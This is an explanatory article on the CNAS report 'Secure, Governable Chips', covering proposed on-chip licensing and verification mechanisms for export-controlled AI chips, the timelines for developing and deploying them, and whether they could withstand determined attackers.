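# The CNAS report "Secure, Governable Chips" and its estimate of how fast on-chip governance could be deployed

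## What the report proposed and how the mechanisms would work

*Secure, Governable Chips* is a policy report that proposes building export rules into AI chips, the specialized data center processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that train and run large AI models. Every AI chip under American export control would contain secure hardware that can verify how its owner is using it, or stop it from working if the owner has no valid license. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, released the report on January 8, 2024, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Onni Aarne, a consultant on compute governance at IAPS, wrote it for US policymakers with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS.

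### The trouble with the export controls

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chip designers, including Nvidia, responded by making chips that fell just under the limits, which was legal. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought these chips were nearly as good for training AI models. In October 2023, BIS rewrote the criteria and dropped the limit on interconnect speed (how fast chips exchange data) that Nvidia had designed around. The new rules also covered some consumer graphics processors and extended license requirements to dozens more countries that might be passing chips on to China.

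Nobody had good figures on smuggling at the time. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Fist and Erich Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, perhaps a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year, and that a concerted effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands annually. Concern about smuggling looks better founded in hindsight. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reported that the two researchers later estimated the 2024 number at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

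To explain why export enforcement lags, Fist and two co-authors retold one smuggler's case in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), CNAS's follow-up to the report. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Exporters check buyers against a government blacklist, but a smuggler can create a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to get it onto the list.

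Aarne, Fist and Withers also argued that the controls hurt the wrong people. Officials cannot see who holds a chip after export, so they restrict whole countries and whole classes of product. As a result, the controls affect honest buyers, American firms lose sales, and foreign manufacturers have a reason to remove American parts from their supply chains. The problem grows as chips and algorithms improve, because a given AI capability then takes fewer chips to develop and the controls have to widen to keep up. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a submission to BIS, said that a cutting-edge general model needed thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, while a leading specialized model, for writing code or predicting protein sequences, needed only tens to hundreds.

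In its October 2023 rule, BIS had asked for hardware-based ways to "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models" and raised the possibility of exempting chips that had them.

### Verification and operating licenses

"Secure, Governable Chips" proposed on-chip governance mechanisms, which it defined as secure mechanisms in a chip or its associated hardware that help verify or enforce rules about the chip's use. Most later writers call them hardware-enabled mechanisms, or HEMs, a term that RAND Corporation researchers introduced in a paper dated ten days after the report.

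Verification lets a chip's user prove something to an outsider. A developer could show how much computation a training run used, or which dataset went into it, without handing over the model or the data. The report proposes using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read, or alter without detection. Counters on the chip record the work, the TEE produces a signed statement of the total, and the outsider checks the signature. The user cannot forge this statement, so the outsider can trust the total. One immediate application the report had in view was compliance with an executive order of October 2023, revoked by President Trump in January 2025, that required developers to report training runs above a set amount of computation.

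An operating license makes verification enforceable, because users could otherwise decline to take part. The license is a cryptographic key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews, and the chip stops working without it. It differs from an export license, which is the government's legal permission to ship the chip. The CNAS report describes using the operating license in two cases, when the owner turns out to have acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement and when the user refuses a verification that the law requires. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which a regulator renews the license and the chip producer administers it. It adds a milder option, in which an expired license slows the chip down.

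IBM and Intel have both sold hardware with features that stay locked until the customer pays for a license. Intel's version, On Demand, has apparently ended. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* noted that the program's code repository was archived in November 2025. These commercial precedents prove less than they may seem to, because smugglers, unlike companies that buy servers from IBM, have no contract to honor or supplier to keep happy.

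### The example architecture

The report's design centers on a security module, a small protected part of the chip that holds secret keys and checks firmware and licenses. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, and the chip's maker can update it. The report proposes putting a hardened module on all high-performance data center AI chips. The module would let the chip run only with valid, current firmware and software and, where the rules require one, a current operating license.

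They offered this as a sketch. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version in firmware, and his account shows what happens inside the chip:

1. At power-up the chip checks the manufacturer's cryptographic signature on the firmware. If anyone has altered the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the chip does not start. Engineers call this secure boot.
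2. The chip compares the firmware's version number with a stored minimum that can only go up. This is rollback protection, and it prevents an owner from reinstalling an old, genuine version that lacks the license check.
3. The chip looks for a license. The license must name this particular chip, carry a higher serial number than any license the chip has used before, and bear the regulator's signature. If no license passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
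4. The chip records the license as spent, adds the license's allowance to a meter, and runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and returns to step 3.

The chip uses a public key stored in its firmware to verify the regulator's signature, so it must first verify the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the pulses that time a processor's operations, and his example license grants 10<sup>15</sup> of them. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under seven days.

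The same module would also force security updates. If researchers found a flaw in the firmware, the authors wrote, users would have to install the corrected version. A chip with no internet connection cannot learn that a newer version exists, so the authority would enforce updates through the license. Before renewing it, the authority could ask for a remote attestation, a cryptographically signed report that proves to a distant party what firmware and software the chip is running. The authority would not renew the license if the owner had not updated.

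Much of this already existed when the report came out. The authors found many of the needed features in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. The iPhone uses them to block unauthorized apps, Google to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and game companies to catch cheats. Wired (2024) described a demonstration from November 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the startup Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict who could run an AI model. For Nvidia's H100, Petrie's reading of the product documents and the December 2024 paper from CNAS give this picture:

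| Part | What it does | State on the H100 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and rollback protection | Rejects altered or outdated firmware | Present |
| TEE with attestation | Protects data in use and signs reports about the chip | Present on single chips; extension to whole clusters still to come |
| Usage counters | Measure operations and data traffic | Largely present; tamper resistance still to come |
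| Secure memory for spent licenses | Prevents reuse of a license | Some present; spare capacity unknown |
| Operating license check | Halts an unlicensed chip | Absent |
| Defense against physical attack | Protects all of the above from an owner with tools | Sophisticated attacks outside the threats Nvidia designed for |

Aarne, Fist and Withers called hardware security the primary technical challenge and thought that firms could probably close the other gaps with moderate effort. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop the hardware security, and favored a staged rollout in the meantime. Firmware updates could put an early operating license on chips bound for risky destinations. The next chips would be tamper-evident, meaning that physical interference leaves marks an inspector can find. Later generations would move toward being tamper-proof,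 meaning that interference fails or disables the device, so less inspection is needed.

### A diverted chip

Today, if a company in Malaysia buys 2,400 AI chips under an export license for use there and then ships them to China, as in the real case, the chips will work in China for as long as they last. With operating licenses, in Petrie's design, each chip would lose the rest of its current allowance when it was powered off for the move. But any unused operating licenses the company already had would still start the chips in China. How long the chips could then run would depend on how many licenses there were and how much computing each one allowed, and there may be a practical minimum on the computing per license. Petrie suggests recording spent licenses in one-time fuses on the chip, but an existing model might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, weekly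 licenses would use up a hundred fuses in under two years, so each license might have to last longer than a week.

Once the Malaysian company has no unused licenses left, the chips need new ones. If the new holders apply in their own name, the regulator refuses. If nobody applies, the chips sit idle, as stolen chips would. But the Malaysian company can apply as though it still had the chips, then quickly forward the license, which is a small file, to China. The module there checks the chip's identity, the serial number and the signature, but not the chip's location. Since all three are genuine, the chip starts.

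Smuggling would still be possible under the license, but a single concealed resale would no longer be enough. Someone on record would have to repeat the fraud at every renewal, which is a deterrent only if somebody checks. "Secure, Governable Chips" therefore says that on-chip mechanisms would need a way to track who owns data center AI chips, along with some form of inspection.

The earlier CNAS paper on smuggling explains how a chip registry and random inspections could work. BIS would keep a registry of exported chips, and owners would report every resale, loss or destruction. Every two weeks, officials would pick chip numbers at random and tell the owners to mail those chips to a nearby US commercial office. The notice would be too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China. Staff would match the number, look for signs of tampering, and return the chip within a day or two.

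The sample can be small. If smugglers have taken *N* chips out of a stock of *S*, a random pick misses all of them with probability 1 − *N*/*S*, and *n* picks in a row miss with probability (1 − *N*/*S*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To catch at least one with confidence *p*, inspectors need

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*).

For a stock of one million chips, 10,000 of them smuggled, and 90 percent confidence, *n* is 229. Sampling every six months therefore takes about 460 inspections a year. If fewer chips are smuggled, *n* is higher. For the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case, it rises to about 960 per half-year. Fist and Grunewald accepted this because they aimed to detect smuggling on the scale of a large training cluster. They also proposed inspecting risky buyers more often than trusted ones.

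When the Malaysian company fails to present a chip for inspection, the regulator stops renewing the operating licenses, and the chips in China stop working once their allowances run out. If the chips didn't require operating licenses, BIS could pursue the shell company, but the chips would keep running.

Location verification, which checks roughly where a chip is, could do part of the inspectors' work. One way to do this is to time the chip's replies to trusted servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply to a server in Australia would show that a chip sold to Indonesia is not in China. A regulator could make such a reply a condition of renewal.

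### The six recommendations

Chip companies would have to do most of the engineering, and the recommendations are largely about getting them to do it. Aarne, Fist and Withers asked the White House for an executive order creating a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), aimed at getting the mechanisms into all export-controlled data center AI chips.

To motivate chip companies, "Secure, Governable Chips" proposed "advance export market commitments". The model is a tool from vaccine policy, in which a government guarantees a market for a product before anyone has developed it. Here the Commerce Department would promise a firm access to foreign markets if its chips had specified security features. It might agree not to extend controls to new countries, to relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, or to replace broad bans with narrower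 rules about particular users and uses. The report stressed that this would cost no public money, and that firms would find the offer attractive because they had lost sales to export controls. But the government would give up some control over exports, and if the security features later failed, the chips would already be abroad.

The report made two further recommendations related to that risk. First, NIST should help fund research outside the chip companies, for example on tamper-proof enclosures, and publish standards and reference designs that the whole industry could adopt. Second, the Commerce and Homeland Security departments should base export permissions for each destination on a chip's security features, and pay outsiders to attack the hardware before anyone relies on it. The report suggested starting with a public prize for breaking the protections on existing chips.

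The fifth recommendation was for the State and Commerce departments to seek the cooperation of allied governments. They would need only a few, mainly Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, because the supply chain for the most advanced chips lies within a handful of allied countries. The sixth was for chip firms to start developing the features early, on the grounds that firms with working features would be the first to sell in any market that opened.

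### Export enforcement now, agreements later

The near-term use was enforcing export controls, but the authors also looked further ahead to international agreements on training and deploying large AI models, where verification would matter more than licenses. States that do not trust one another could each have their chips attest to how much computation a training run used. The authors hoped this would allow quicker and more flexible arrangements than an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This use is harder because a treaty mechanism must convince the rival whose chips it governs, whereas an export control has to satisfy only the government that imposes it. Aarne continued this work in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which proposed adding a dedicated processor to each AI chip that could make verifiable claims about its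 past and future behavior. Aarne and Petrie saw international governance as the processor's most valuable use.

The two uses share hardware, which is part of the case for starting early. "Secure, Governable Chips" argued that once the features are in the chips, governments need not switch them on until they have a reason to.

### Monitoring and back doors

A government-backed mechanism inside a chip invites comparison with the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency device with a back door through which officials could read private data. Aarne, Fist and Withers maintained that their design needed neither a back door nor secret monitoring. In verification, the user makes the claim, knows what it contains, and keeps the underlying code and data private. An operating license requires no channel into the chip, because the authority signs a file that the owner can load even on a machine with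 no network connection. The mechanisms would apply mainly to data center chips, although the report allowed for limited versions on consumer graphics processors if those came under export control. Fist and his later co-authors preferred to compare the idea with Apple's Secure Enclave, which makes an iPhone less worth stealing by ensuring that it runs only legitimate system software.

This answers the surveillance concern well, since the license check doesn't read what the chip is computing. It answers the concern about control less completely, because an authority that can decline to renew a smuggler's license can decline to renew anyone's. The December 2024 CNAS paper denies that licensing implies a power to shut chips down remotely at will, and suggests that issuing a license could require several parties to agree. Petrie describes much the same mechanism but considers it an advantage that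 regulators could withhold licenses broadly if a frontier AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. In practice, the difference between the two positions depends mostly on how long a license lasts. A one-week license is close to an off switch, while a one-year license gives an owner plenty of time to object but also gives a smuggler a year to use the chip. Sastry and colleagues thought the downsides were serious enough that remote enforcement might be warranted only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

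## How long the report said it would take

"Secure, Governable Chips" estimates that leading chip firms could engineer adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years if they put real effort into it. What counts as adequate depends on who is expected to attack the chip. Making most AI chips governable would take longer, because it would also require building the security into a new generation of chips and replacing the chips already in data centers.

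### Three kinds of adversary

Aarne, Fist and Withers followed cybersecurity usage, in which an adversary is anyone trying to defeat a mechanism. A company dodging a regulation qualifies as much as a hostile state does. Writing for CNAS, they distinguished three contexts, and O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, reproduce the definitions:

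- In a minimally adversarial context, attackers "do not spend much on attacks" and are very averse to anyone discovering them.
- In a covertly adversarial context, attackers will spend substantial resources but "still want to avoid being caught".
- In an openly adversarial context, attackers will spend very significant resources and do not care who finds out.

The hardware a chip needs in each context depends on the attacker's budget and fear of exposure. Someone who spends little will have trouble getting past the protections commercial chips already have, so a firmware update with an early operating license may be enough in a minimally adversarial context. Tamper-evident hardware suits covertly adversarial contexts, because the owner can lose its license and its supply of chips if an inspector finds signs of an attack. In an openly adversarial context, evidence of tampering doesn't deter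 attackers, so the chip has to be tamper-proof.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, made much the same distinction. They considered a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking what a chip had already done. For promises about future use, they wanted an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in, since an owner could otherwise make a promise, later break the mechanism and keep using the chip.

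Exported chips can pass from one context to another. In the Malaysian smuggling case, the shell company was a covert adversary because it needed to satisfy inspectors. Whoever received the chips in China could have attacked them openly, because no American inspector would ever see them. A chip's protection therefore has to match where the chip might end up, which is not always the destination on the export license.

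This limits what the firmware stage can do for export controls. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed that stage as an extra precaution for exports that were going ahead anyway.

### What each estimate covers

"Secure, Governable Chips" gave no timeline for the firmware stage more specific than the "short term". Three months later, Petrie guessed that a proof of concept for his firmware license would take three months to develop and a more robust version six months. He thought the job was probably simpler than adding the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on some of its chips in 2021, because a license check does not need to distinguish between kinds of work. He also warned that the estimate was hard to make without design details that chip firms keep private. The estimate covers writing the firmware, but not setting up a licensing authority or getting the firmware onto chips.

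The estimate of 18 months to four years applies to the later stages, since CNAS's summary ties it to adequate hardware security, "particularly for tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing". The lower figure is a best case, given as "as little as 18 months of involved technical effort". The summary gives one range for both kinds of protection, although tamper-proofing is clearly harder. The range could reasonably mean closer to 18 months for tamper-evident chips and closer to four years for tamper-proof ones, but the wording leaves this unclear.

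People online have also attributed a longer estimate to the report, of four to eight years to develop fully tamper-proof chips. That estimate is consistent with the summary only if "adequate" there means less than full protection against an openly adversarial state. Because this is uncertain, it would be unwise to plan on four years as the upper limit for chips that must stay secure when an adversary has them.

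Aarne, Fist and Withers also gave a looser estimate for both developing and deploying the mechanisms, which was "months in the most optimistic case, years in the most likely case". The optimistic case presumably refers to the firmware stage or to a very limited deployment, since 18 months of hardware engineering would leave little time for anything else.

### What the firms would have to do

All the hardware figures assume that a leading chip firm wants to do the work. In a 2024 interview with Federal News Network, a radio outlet that covers the US government, Aarne said Nvidia had told him that it would need several years to implement the mechanisms fully, even if it started immediately. He distinguished this estimate from "how quickly they could really do it if they really had to".

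Nvidia's "several years" is compatible with the upper part of the CNAS range, so it did not contradict the report, but it makes 18 months look like a forecast for a firm under pressure. Nvidia also had an interest in quoting a long time. Aarne said in the same interview that chip makers were concerned that some customers would not want chips with these features, and a company that expects a requirement to reduce its sales is not a neutral judge of how soon it could comply.

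Outsiders have little information with which to correct Nvidia's answer, because the company does not publish its design timelines. Petrie and Aarne could only report that, according to some sources, a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout. They roughly estimated that adding changes to all leading designs would take one to four years.

The amount of redesign the mechanisms require is therefore important. Aarne told Federal News Network that large AI chips already contain a security module, which designers could probably expand and reprogram. He expected the redesign to be significant but the work to be familiar to the companies. Physical protection is a different kind of work, and outside labs could do part of it.

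Once a security feature has been engineered, it still has to wait for a new chip design that can include it. Nvidia launched the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in 2022 and its successor, Blackwell, in 2024. At that pace, a feature that just missed the deadline for one design could wait about two years for the next. The CNAS summary does not specify whether its estimate of technical effort includes this wait.

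Aarne, Fist and Withers also did not estimate what the work would cost. Without a budget or a number of engineers, it is hard to tell whether 18 months is an estimate for a normal product team or a crash program. Petrie and Aarne later considered how much such hardware might add to a data center's costs. They guessed that an increase of 1 to 2 percent would be a significant burden in typical circumstances, but that the threshold would rise to 5 percent if regulations required the hardware and 20 percent with high-level support. These guesses are about what buyers would tolerate and do not cover the cost of development.

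### From the first chip to most chips

When the first chips with a governance mechanism ship, nearly all the world's computing power is in chips without one. How long the new chips take to make up most of the AI chips in use depends mostly on how fast the total is growing.

Suppose that every new AI chip has the mechanism from some date onward, and that total computing power grows by a factor *g* each year. If no old chips retire, the old computing power stays constant while the total multiplies by *g*<sup>*t*</sup> over *t* years. The share with the mechanism is then

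share = 1 − 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Annual growth factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 96% | 2.1 years |

To gauge the actual pace, Petrie and Aarne used data on Nvidia's installed computing power from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They concluded from it that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. The formula can convert this displacement time into a growth rate. If "no longer useful" means that old chips provide a tenth of total computing power, then the total must be growing by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3 a year. If it means a twentieth, the factor is about 2.2 to 3.0. Doubling each year is therefore a reasonable working assumption,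 though perhaps a cautious one.

Growth may not continue at this rate. Petrie and Aarne noted that AI computing would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity if the trend ran past 2030. Slower growth would also slow replacement, because there would be fewer new chips to outnumber the old ones. At a growth factor of 1.5, reaching 90 percent takes over two years longer than at 2.

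Retiring old chips shortens the wait. If owners scrap a fifth of the remaining old computing power each year and the total still doubles annually, the share with the mechanism is 60 percent after one year, 84 percent after two and about 94 percent after three. Owners already have some reason to scrap old chips, which take up space and power that newer chips would use better. But a large American company may sell the chips it retires to another buyer, and those chips would remain in the installed base.

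Incomplete adoption slows and limits the mechanism's spread. If only 80 percent of new computing power has the mechanism, the share of all computing power with it reaches 70 percent after three years of annual doubling and can never exceed 80 percent. Chips that Chinese firms design and make for themselves would fall outside an American requirement, so worldwide adoption near 100 percent is unlikely without an international agreement. Enforcing American export controls only requires the mechanism on the chips those controls cover, and a requirement could come closer to full adoption among them.

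Retrofitting, or adding a mechanism to chips already in use, can save a lot of time. If computing power doubles every year, retrofitting half of the old computing power saves exactly one year. O'Gara and colleagues considered retrofits especially valuable for this reason, and thought approaches requiring major changes to chip design looked less promising.

Petrie and Aarne described several ways to deploy on-chip governance. A technician could plug a separate security processor into a spare slot in the server, or replace an existing part such as the network controller. These options need less help from the chip's designer, but an attacker may find it easier to separate an added part from the chip. Firmware is even faster to deploy, but the manufacturer has to sign it, and it can rely only on the hardware security the chip already has.

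A firmware retrofit also needs the owner's cooperation. Existing chips have no license check, so an owner who declines the update can keep using the old firmware. Large cloud companies would probably comply with a legal requirement to install the update, but smugglers would not, and chips already in China would be the last to receive it.

### Putting the times together

Later writers have combined development and deployment into longer totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the CNAS report for 18 months to four years of development, followed by another four years until deployment is sufficiently widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. This eight-year maximum is easy to confuse with the eight years in the online reading of the report, which covers only the development of tamper-proof chips.

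Petrie and Aarne added their estimate of one to four years for design changes to the displacement time from Epoch's data, and got a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives shorter estimates, with a lead time of one to three years to add a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers. For new chips with stronger security, it estimates two to five years, including the time they would take to saturate the stock of computing power.

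| Source | Development | Spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, citing the CNAS report | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne, new hardware | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, new chips | Not separated | Not separated | 2–5 years |

The two-year total is hard to reconcile with the rate at which new chips replace old ones. Even if development took only one year and total computing power doubled in the next, chips with the mechanism would provide only half of it. Reaching saturation within two years would require much faster growth, mass retirement of old chips, or a low threshold for saturation. The two longer ranges agree fairly well, but they are not independent evidence, since Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the later paper.

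Petrie and Aarne count from when the manufacturer begins active work. The CNAS estimate also starts from that point, because it measures technical effort by leading firms. The hardware security would therefore have been due between July 2025 and January 2028 only if a leading firm had started in earnest when the report was published in January 2024. In his interview that year, Aarne still spoke hypothetically about Nvidia starting work.

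If the leading firms instead started in January 2027, they would finish the hardware security between July 2028 and January 2031, based on the CNAS figures. If suitable chips then shipped immediately and computing power doubled every year, 90 percent of it would come from chips with the mechanism by some point between late 2031 and spring 2034. Waiting for a new chip generation would push back both ends of that range.

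Aarne, Fist and Withers warned that the need for highly effective controls could become acute within several years if AI capabilities and risks kept growing as they had in 2022 and 2023. By their estimates, the strongest protection might well arrive after it was needed, which is a good reason to deploy the weaker stages first. Ansari argues that development and deployment would take about as long as chip manufacturing will remain concentrated enough for hardware governance to be practical.

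O'Gara and colleagues pointed out that delay also leaves more old chips without the mechanism. If total computing power doubles each year, delaying the first shipment by a year doubles the computing power in those chips. The new chips would take just as long to reach a 90 percent share, but the remaining 10 percent would represent twice as much computing power. That matters most for uses that need a fixed amount of computing, such as training a specialized model on tens or hundreds of chips, because the old chips can still do that work no matter how many new ones are added.

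## Whether the protections would hold against a determined attacker

Aarne, Fist and Withers conceded that the security on existing chips was not good enough for export control. According to CNAS's summary, firms do not typically design commercial security features to stop a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware. Nvidia built the H100's protections for cloud computing, where customers share machines and want to keep their data from one another. In that setting, the chip's owner has little reason to attack it. Under export controls, the owner may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and years to work on it. Ansari quotes a RAND paper from the same month, which found that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

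The report is nonetheless optimistic. It assumes that firms can harden the existing technology enough, that compromising one chip does not compromise the rest, and that the mechanisms are worth having even while many chips lack them.

### Hardening what already exists

The CNAS report cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave as evidence that such hardware can resist attack. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, agreed that the Secure Enclave had largely held up in recent years but rejected the comparison. Defeating an export control regime is worth far more than breaking into a phone, so he expected an adversary to spend far more on it. A state could buy chips in bulk to experiment on, study the firmware for flaws, and try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. Rohlf concluded that an implementation would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value.

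He is right about the incentives, so the iPhone is weak evidence. A closer precedent is the cryptographic coprocessor, a device that guards secret keys inside a protective enclosure. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone did break an older IBM model. Even so, they thought states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. They could not estimate how much each additional device would cost a state to break, which is the figure an export official would most want to know.

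AI chips are also harder to enclose than coprocessors. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without letting an attacker's tools in. Technicians also need access for repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If nobody can open an enclosure without disabling the chips inside, the data center needs spare chips to cover such failures.

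Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated weaknesses in current trusted execution environments (TEEs), on which the report's verification scheme depends. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay on the forum of the blockchain research company Flashbots, attributes much of this to a lack of demand for high security. It notes that Intel removed a stronger form of memory protection from its TEE because it slowed the processor. This supports the CNAS view that hardening is possible, but also suggests that chip firms won't do it unprompted, since buyers of AI chips are paying for speed.

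### One break or thousands

Rohlf's most useful point is about how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. Suppose an attacker spends *F* to find a method and then *c* to apply it to each of *N* chips. The total is

cost = *F* + *cN*.

If all the chips share a software flaw, *c* is close to zero. An attacker who spends $50 million finding the flaw pays $5,000 per chip to unlock 10,000 chips, but only $500 per chip to unlock 100,000. Suppose instead that each chip has its own secret key, and that extracting one takes $20,000 of laboratory work. Unlocking 100,000 chips then costs $2 billion on top of *F*. These dollar figures are illustrative, but the difference is real, and Rohlf argued that a mechanism has to leave attackers in the second situation. His example was a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences, so no two chips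 share a key.

Even with unique keys, all chips of a given model run the same firmware and so share its flaws. "Secure, Governable Chips" proposes forced updates, which work well against many flaws, though not immediately. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner can ignore an update for three months if licenses last that long. Forced updates fail against a flaw that lets the owner skip the license check, because the owner can then keep using the chip without updating it.

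Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed a design meant to avoid this single point of failure. His earlier firmware license relied on one check per chip. The new design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling some simple operation that the chip needs in order to compute correctly:

1. When the chip powers up, every block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to do its operation.
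2. Each block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and counts down as the chip works. At zero it stops again.

To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The chip also holds no secret key to extract, because checking a signature takes only a public key. Petrie estimated that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100.

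This would also close one of the gaps in the Malaysian smuggling case. Under the firmware design, a smuggler could ship chips to China along with a stock of unused licenses. In this design, each license is issued for a random number that the chip has just generated, so old licenses are useless after a restart. The shell company could still relay the new numbers and licenses between the chips and the regulator, though, so the regulator would still need a way to locate the chips.

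Petrie's main test case was a secret, non-state project with $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows at most $100,000 per chip, including research, and the design succeeds if unlocking them costs more. He treated a state attacking chips openly as a more ambitious case.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leaves little room in each block for the defenses that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary. Blocks five times the size would still take up only about 2.5 percent of the chip, so this objection alone doesn't rule out the design. Shared weaknesses are a bigger problem. Thousands of identical blocks could all have the same design flaw, which is why Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip. And anyone who stole the authorizer's private key could issue licenses for every chip that accepts it. Petrie would require several parties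 to sign each license jointly and would give different batches of chips different keys. But he also wants the matching public keys wired permanently into the circuit, so a forced update could not replace a stolen key on chips already sold.

### Chips without the mechanism

Rohlf also argued that the mechanism offers "no protection at all" unless every chip powerful enough to fall under the export controls has it, because an adversary will use chips that lack it. He noted that China had signaled plans to start at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024.

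An adversary will use unprotected chips first, but once newer chips make up most of the total, there may not be enough old ones left to train a leading general model. The objection that adversaries can rely on unprotected chips is much stronger for specialized models, which need far fewer.

It will also get stronger if developers can pool distant chips. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on chips spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest training runs.

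The RAND paper, by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, included a mechanism against this kind of pooling. According to its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper presents two mechanisms for limiting the use of American-designed chips. Ansari describes both. Offline Licensing resembles the CNAS operating license, except that an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping. Fixed Set lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorized group of other chips, so that a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into one large cluster.

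Aarne, Fist and Withers discussed a similar limit from BIS's request for comment, which would have capped communication outside the group at less than one gigabyte per second. The case for such limits has since weakened. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and rates the on-chip version of the idea as speculative. Fixed Set also wouldn't restrict older chips, which could still connect to anything.

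The RAND researchers were at least as cautious as CNAS about physical security, writing that "more research is needed" to keep the mechanisms secure in an adversary's hands. Lennart Heim, one of the seven, argued on his blog in 2024 for tempering enthusiasm about hardware-enabled mechanisms. He also co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which described remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven". Heim had helped to develop these ideas, so his caution is hard to attribute to hostility towards them.

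Better engineering cannot solve the problem of chips that Chinese firms make for themselves. As those chips improve, people in China have less need to break into American ones. The assessments Ansari collected differ on how close Chinese chips are to Western ones. One puts China generations behind in key areas such as the most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. According to another, Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

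### Inspections and the cost of evasion

The CNAS report proposed a staged rollout, with substantial testing before the mechanisms were used in settings such as exports of controlled chips to China. This is a sensible way to introduce unproven security, but it means the mechanisms would come last to China, the main target of the controls.

Inspections can make up for some weakness in the hardware. Ansari argues that even a state with specialized laboratories could not afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and that its more dangerous option is to tamper with the design or the factory, which would compromise a whole production run. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for tamper-evident hardware, on the model of nuclear inspections.

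This could work well for a company that has to stay in business under the regulator's supervision. Petrie and Aarne expected such a company to limit any cheating to a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to a small number of chips that it could plausibly report as lost. They acknowledged that fear of exposure has limits. Dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig the company's cars to pass emissions tests.

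Once a chip has gone where inspectors cannot follow, everything depends on whether the operating license holds.

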